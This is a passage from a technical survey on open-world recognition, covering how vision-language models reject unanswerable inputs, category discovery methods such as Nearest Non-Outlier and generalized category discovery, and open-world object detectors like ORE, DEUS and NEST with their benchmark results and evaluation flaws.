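Many newer vision-language models reply in text, so a user can tell them to answer "unknown" when nothing fits. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models decline to answer when a multiple-choice question about a picture has no valid answer. They removed the right answer from the options, swapped the options for unrelated ones, or paired the question with an unrelated picture. A model scored only if it answered the normal version of a question correctly and declined to answer the altered one, so that it could not score well by refusing every question.

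The table shows results for questions with the right answer removed, which is similar to removing an image's correct class name from CLIP's list. The second column shows accuracy on the normal questions alone.

| Model | Normal questions | Both versions, no hint | With a "none of the above" option | With an instruction to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
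| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 almost always chose a wrong option unless it could reject all the options listed. Adding "none of the above" helped it greatly but made LLaVA-NeXT 34B perform much worse, so no single wording suited every model.

Models released between July 2024 and February 2025 did far better on a simpler task. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked six models to sort 3,000 ImageNet photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and to answer "unknown" if none applied. No class applied to 1,200 of the photographs. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% of these and, judging by its precision, only about 2% of the others. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, rejected 72% of the 1,200 and hardly any of the others.

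The results were much worse on heart recordings. The models had to label each recording as normal or abnormal and reject pictures of random lines. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B both rejected all 500 pictures, but they also rejected most of the 1,000 real recordings (about 890 and 760, respectively). Qwen 2 7B, an older and much smaller model from the same family as Qwen 2.5 72B, rejected 99% of the pictures and almost no real recordings, so larger models aren't necessarily better at this. Wang and Nalisnick also asked models to classify galaxies whose shape human volunteers disagreed about. Accuracy fell as the disagreement grew, and the option to answer "unknown" barely helped.

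The researchers tested whether a model detects that a picture is unclear by having it write 20 captions for the picture and measuring how much they differed. Captions for photographs became more varied as the researchers added noise, and the pictures that a model rejected had more varied captions than those it accepted. But captions for ambiguous galaxies were no more varied than captions for clear ones. The models have probably learned too little about galaxies to recognise an unclear case, and an instruction to reject can't fix that. The newest models in this study date from February 2025, so its scores don't indicate how often current models make these mistakes.

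Good results on a standard collection can also hide mistakes that occur only with unusual pictures. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched billions of web images for pictures that make a model answer yes when asked if they show an object that isn't there. Testing three models on 380 kinds of object, they found more than 950,000 such pictures, using a separate object detector to check that the object was absent. The pictures formed over 19,000 groups of similar images. Some mistakes were easy to explain, such as reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides. Others were stranger, such as reporting a leopard in pictures of beads.

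The total isn't an error rate, because the search was designed to find failures. But many of the same pictures also misled seven other models, so the failures aren't limited to the three models used in the search. Training PaliGemma, one of those three, on the pictures that had fooled it reduced the problem, much as hard negatives did for SAM 3.

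## What can a system do with the inputs it has rejected?

A classifier that correctly rejects a bicycle will keep rejecting bicycles until it learns the class. Bendale and Boult made that learning part of the task in *Towards Open World Recognition*. They define open-world recognition as a cycle in which the system labels inputs from known classes and rejects the rest, people collect and label the rejected inputs, and the system adds the new classes. The system should add them without retraining from scratch, because training a network on 1,000 classes took five or six days at the time.

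### Adding a class by adding a point

Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, extends a simple classifier called nearest class mean, which stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns an input to the class with the closest average. Nearest Non-Outlier gives each class a score that falls to zero at a distance $\tau$:

$$s_i(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \rVert$$

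Here $\mu_i$ is the average of class $i$, and $W$ is a transformation, learned in advance, that makes distances more useful for telling classes apart. (The published formula also has a constant factor, which doesn't affect any decision.) If no class has a positive score, the system answers "unknown". To add a class, it averages that class's labelled examples and stores the result as a new $\mu_i$.

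Suppose a system is trained to recognize automobiles, with an average of (4, 1, 0), and trucks, with an average of (3, 4, 0). It uses $\tau = 2$ and no transformation. Among 100 rejected pictures, a person finds 60 bicycles, 25 automobiles half hidden behind hedges and 15 assorted objects. The bicycles average (2, 0, 0), and the system adds that point as the average for a new bicycle class.

| Picture | Features | Automobile | Truck | Bicycle (added) | Answer before | Answer after |
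|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (4, 1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.12 | automobile | automobile |
| Bicycle | (2, 0, 0) | −0.12 | −1.06 | 1.00 | unknown | bicycle |
| Half-hidden car | (1.5, 1, 0) | −0.25 | −0.68 | 0.44 | unknown | bicycle |

The system now recognises bicycles, but it also labels half-hidden cars as bicycles. Returning the 25 cars to the automobile class hardly helps, because if that class already has 1,000 examples, its average moves only to (3.94, 1, 0), which is still too far from them. Giving automobiles a second average for half-hidden cars would fix the problem. The 15 other objects can't be used until there are enough of one kind to form a class.

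Bendale and Boult tested the algorithm on ImageNet's 2010 collection, with 500 classes to learn and 500 that stayed unknown. They learned $W$ from 50 or 200 initial classes, which took 15 and 22 hours respectively, and then added the others by computing averages. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, Nearest Non-Outlier was almost 74% more accurate, in relative terms, than nearest class mean. Nearest class mean was a weak baseline because it never rejects anything and gets every unknown image wrong, but adding a threshold on its softmax probabilities barely helped.

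The speed comes from leaving $W$ unchanged. *Online Open World Recognition* (2016) points out that the algorithm learns $W$ only once, from the initial classes. If $W$ drops a detail that didn't help distinguish those classes, two new classes that differ only in that detail will have nearly the same average.

Labelling rejected inputs takes the most work. When new classes are rare, as with the moths in Panama, most of what a system rejects may belong to known classes. *Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019) reduces the labelling work for robots by using images from the web. Some users don't want the new classes at all. Systems that choose which images a person should label usually pick ones the classifier is unsure about, so they can waste labels on unknown classes. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi, 2026) filters out likely unknowns first.

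### Sorting images without labels

A system can also group the rejected images by itself. Novel category discovery uses labelled images of known classes to help sort unlabelled images into new ones, and assumes that every unlabelled image belongs to a new class. A pool of rejected images meets this assumption only if the system never rejects an image of a known class by mistake. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption, so its method must recognise images of known classes, such as half-hidden cars, as well as group images of new ones, such as bicycles.

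Their method starts with a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet images without labels. They fine-tune its last block with two contrastive losses. The first uses all the images and pulls together two distorted copies of the same picture:

$$\mathcal{L}^u_i = -\log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_i' / t}}{\sum_{n \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_n / t}}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the vectors that describe the two copies, the sum runs over the other pictures in the batch, and $t$ is a constant. The second loss moves the vectors of labelled pictures of the same class closer together. The first loss has a weight of 0.65 and the second has a weight of 0.35.

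The method then sorts the images with a variant of k-means clustering:

1. Place one centre at the average of each labelled class.
2. Choose further centres among the unlabelled images, one for each new class.
3. Assign every unlabelled image to its nearest centre, but keep labelled images with their own class.
4. Move each centre to the average of its images, and repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

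The groups have no names, so scoring requires matching them to the true classes. Accuracy is the share of unlabelled images whose group is matched to their true class, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching that maximizes it.

Suppose a method sorts 60 trucks (a known class) and 60 bicycles (a new class) into two groups. The first group has 50 trucks and 45 bicycles, and the second has 10 trucks and 15 bicycles. Overall accuracy is highest when the first group is matched to trucks and the second to bicycles. Accuracy is then 83% on trucks, 25% on bicycles and 54% overall.

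Vaze and colleagues found that earlier code matched groups to known classes and to new classes separately. In this example, the first group could then count as trucks for one score and as bicycles for the other. The method would score 83% and 75% even though it hardly separated the two. Even with a single matching, the score measures how well a method groups inputs, not whether it names the groups correctly. A method that put every truck in the bicycle group and every bicycle in the truck group would score 100%.

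The next table compares their method with plain k-means on the pretrained features and with UNO+, a novel category discovery method that they adapted to the harder task. The last column shows how many classes their method estimated, followed by the true number.

| Images | K-means, new | UNO+, known | UNO+, new | Their method, known | Their method, new | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 98.3% | 53.8% | 97.9% | 88.2% | 9 / 10 |
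| CIFAR-100 | 50.8% | 80.6% | 47.2% | 76.2% | 66.5% | 100 / 100 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 71.3% | 95.0% | 57.9% | 89.8% | 66.3% | 109 / 100 |
| Birds | 32.1% | 49.0% | 28.1% | 56.6% | 48.7% | 231 / 200 |
| Cars | 13.8% | 70.5% | 18.6% | 57.6% | 29.9% | 230 / 196 |
| Dried plants | 12.8% | 53.7% | 14.7% | 51.0% | 27.0% | 520 / 683 |

UNO+ is often better on known classes but always worse on new ones, because its classifier overfits to the labelled classes. On ImageNet, however, plain k-means beat both methods on new classes. The transformer had already trained on unlabelled ImageNet images, probably including many from those classes, so discovering them is easier than sorting truly unfamiliar inputs.

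The accuracy figures are for a method that is given the true number of classes. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) also takes this number as given. To estimate it, Vaze and colleagues run k-means with different numbers of groups and keep the number that best recovers the labelled classes, since too few groups merge some of these classes and too many split them.

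This works only if the new classes are about as broad as the known ones. The images alone don't determine how broad a class should be, since the same photographs of cars could be grouped by manufacturer, model or variant. Rare classes are another difficulty. The method missed 163 of the 683 plant species, probably because many species have few pictures and merge with their neighbours.

The method also has to start again whenever new images arrive. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) lists continual discovery, where new classes keep appearing, and on-the-fly discovery, where the system must sort each input immediately, as separate tasks. It uses the term "semantic category discovery" for naming the groups.

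### How ORE learns new objects

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) extended the open-world cycle to object detectors. Its system, ORE, has to find unknown objects, label them "unknown" and learn their classes once people provide labels. Ordinary training makes unknown objects harder to find because it treats every unlabelled object as background.

ORE therefore makes its own labels for unknown objects. Its detector proposes boxes and scores how likely each is to contain any object. ORE takes the highest-scoring boxes that don't overlap a labelled object and labels them "unknown". Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong, for example when a box contains only a patch of wall.

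Contrastive clustering then separates the classes in feature space. ORE keeps a prototype $p_i$ for each known class and one for "unknown", and updates them gradually from recent features. For an object of class $c$ with features $f$, the loss adds up these terms:

$$\ell(f, p_i) = \begin{cases} D(f, p_i) & \text{if } i = c \\ \max\{0,\ \Delta - D(f, p_i)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D$ is distance, and $\Delta$ is the minimum distance that ORE is trained to keep between an object and the prototypes of other classes. If $\Delta$ is 10 and a truck lies 2 units from the truck prototype, 7 from the automobile prototype and 12 from the unknown one, the loss is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5.

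ORE decides whether a box is unknown by using the energy score from out-of-distribution detection with its sign reversed, so unknown objects should have higher energy. The ordinary car from the first example gets −7.13 and the bicycle −4.17. ORE fits one Weibull curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, then classifies the box as known or unknown according to which curve makes its energy more probable.

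### Remembering the old classes

Networks that train only on new classes tend to lose the ability to recognize the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Joseph and colleagues tested for it by training detectors on 80 classes in four stages of 20. After the second stage, an ordinary detector's mean average precision over the first 20 classes had fallen from 56.2% to 4.1%.

ORE's remedy is replay, which means storing at least 50 examples of each class and fine-tuning on this balanced set after each stage. This kept its mAP on the first 20 classes at 52.4%. The ordinary detector reached 51.1% with the same remedy, so replay accounts for almost all of the improvement. With only 10 examples per class, ORE still reached 46.8%.

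After the fourth stage, ORE's mAP was 30.0% on the first 60 classes and 13.4% on the last 20. A detector with access to all the labels reached only 32.5% and 19.3%, so forgetting explains only a small part of these low figures, and the later classes are harder to detect.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Objects in Semantic Topology*, plotted ORE's features and found that, even with replay, learning new classes badly distorted the arrangement of the old ones. They use a language model's embedding of each class name as a fixed point for that class, and train the detector to keep the class's features near it. Random fixed points also beat earlier systems, though by less, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the points fixed, as in class anchor clustering.

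*Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (Heo, Park and Park, 2026) addresses interference between old and new classes during replay. Its system, DEUS, splits the classifier into an old and a new half and trains each half to respond more strongly to its own classes. After the last stage, this raised mAP from 48.1% to 50.5% on the first 60 classes and from 29.7% to 32.8% on the last 20. *REAL-OW* (2026) stores no old examples and uses low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to a network.

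### How many unknown objects do detectors find?

Later papers measure unknown recall, the share of annotated unknown objects for which the detector draws a sufficiently accurate box labelled "unknown". The table shows results on ORE's sequence of classes, with 20, 40 and 60 classes known. The last two columns give mAP after the fourth stage. OrthogonalDet, a 2024 detector, appears twice because Heo and colleagues reran it after correcting duplicated annotations in the benchmark.

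| Detector | Recall, 20 known | Recall, 40 known | Recall, 60 known | mAP, first 60 | mAP, last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 12.4% |
| OrthogonalDet, published | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 42.4% | 24.3% |
| OrthogonalDet, rerun | 36.3% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 49.1% | 31.5% |
| IPOW (February 2026) | 50.1% | 41.9% | 46.3% | – | – |
| DEUS (March 2026) | 65.1% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 50.5% | 32.8% |
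| NEST (November 2026) | 43.5% | 31.0% | 36.4% | 42.3% | 25.0% |

The IPOW figures come from *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), and the NEST figures come from *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). ORE missed at least 95% of the unknown objects, so detectors have improved a lot since 2021. The size of the improvement is uncertain because unknown recall does not penalize false boxes. A detector that covered the whole picture with a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown" would find almost every unknown object.

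Zhang and colleagues left DEUS out of their comparison because NEST keeps at most 100 boxes per image, while they believe DEUS keeps a varying number, as a similar system does, up to 10,000. They also tested how much of NEST's lead came from drawing more "unknown" boxes. On a version of the benchmark with the classes in random order, NEST's recall with 20 known classes was 42.5%, against 14.4% for OrthogonalDet. When they limited NEST to as many "unknown" boxes as OrthogonalDet, about 12 per image, its recall fell to 20.7%.

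The NEST paper also traced where a detector loses unknown objects. It gave an ordinary detector a "not known" output that covered both background and unknown objects. The detector drew a good box around 61% of the unknown objects and labelled it "unknown", but only 0.5% of the unknown objects remained after the final selection, which kept the 100 highest-scoring boxes. A patch of wall got a higher "not known" score than a zebra did, because a zebra resembles a horse.

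Reversing the order of the "not known" scores alone raised recall to 37.6%. NEST learns from known objects to predict how well a box fits whatever is inside it, and ranks the boxes by that prediction. This gave the 43.5% recall shown in the table, so this detector's main difficulty was choosing among boxes it had already drawn.

### Problems with the original test

ORE's energy step needs labelled unknown objects to fit its second curve, although the task is supposed to provide none. Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, criticised this as a leak of information. Without the step, the number of unknown objects that ORE gave a known label rose from 8,234 to 12,064, close to the ordinary detector's 13,396. Later comparisons, such as the one in *Open World DETR* (2022), leave the step out because of the leak.

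*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found a related problem in ORE's code, which kept training the network on the validation images that contained the labelled unknowns. When the network was frozen during this step, mAP on known classes fell from 58.5% to 54.0%, and ORE rejected many known objects.

Zhao and colleagues also objected to the test images. Some came from a dataset with labels for only 20 classes, so a correct box around a traffic light could count as a mistake. Others were near-duplicates. They proposed a replacement benchmark with more fully labelled images and two measures, one for finding unknown objects and one for labelling the found objects "unknown". If a detector draws accurate boxes around 60 of 100 unknown objects but labels 20 of those 60 as known classes, it scores 60% on the first measure and 67% on the second.

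### Saying what kind of unknown it is

NEST also places each unknown object in a broader category, such as "animal" or "furniture". This could help a vehicle, since an unfamiliar animal, unlike a fallen tree, may move by itself. The system models each known class as a bell curve in feature space and builds a category from the curves of its known members, widening them to leave room for other members. To learn how much to widen them, it hides a known class such as giraffe during training and checks whether giraffes are still assigned to "animal".

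In the random-order test with 60 known classes, NEST chose the right category for 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found, compared with 45.4% for the best of four older methods. It found and correctly categorised 26.7% of all unknown objects. The designer supplies the list of categories, so NEST cannot propose a new category.

In both ORE's test and Bendale and Boult's, the labels for each new class come from the dataset rather than from what the system rejected, so neither test covers the whole cycle. A detector that never found an unknown object could still learn the next 20 classes. In ORE's test, the ordinary detector with replay reached an mAP of 37.5% over the first 40 classes, compared with 39.0% for ORE. In actual use, people would label only what the detector had flagged, so a kind of object it always mistook for background would never become a class.
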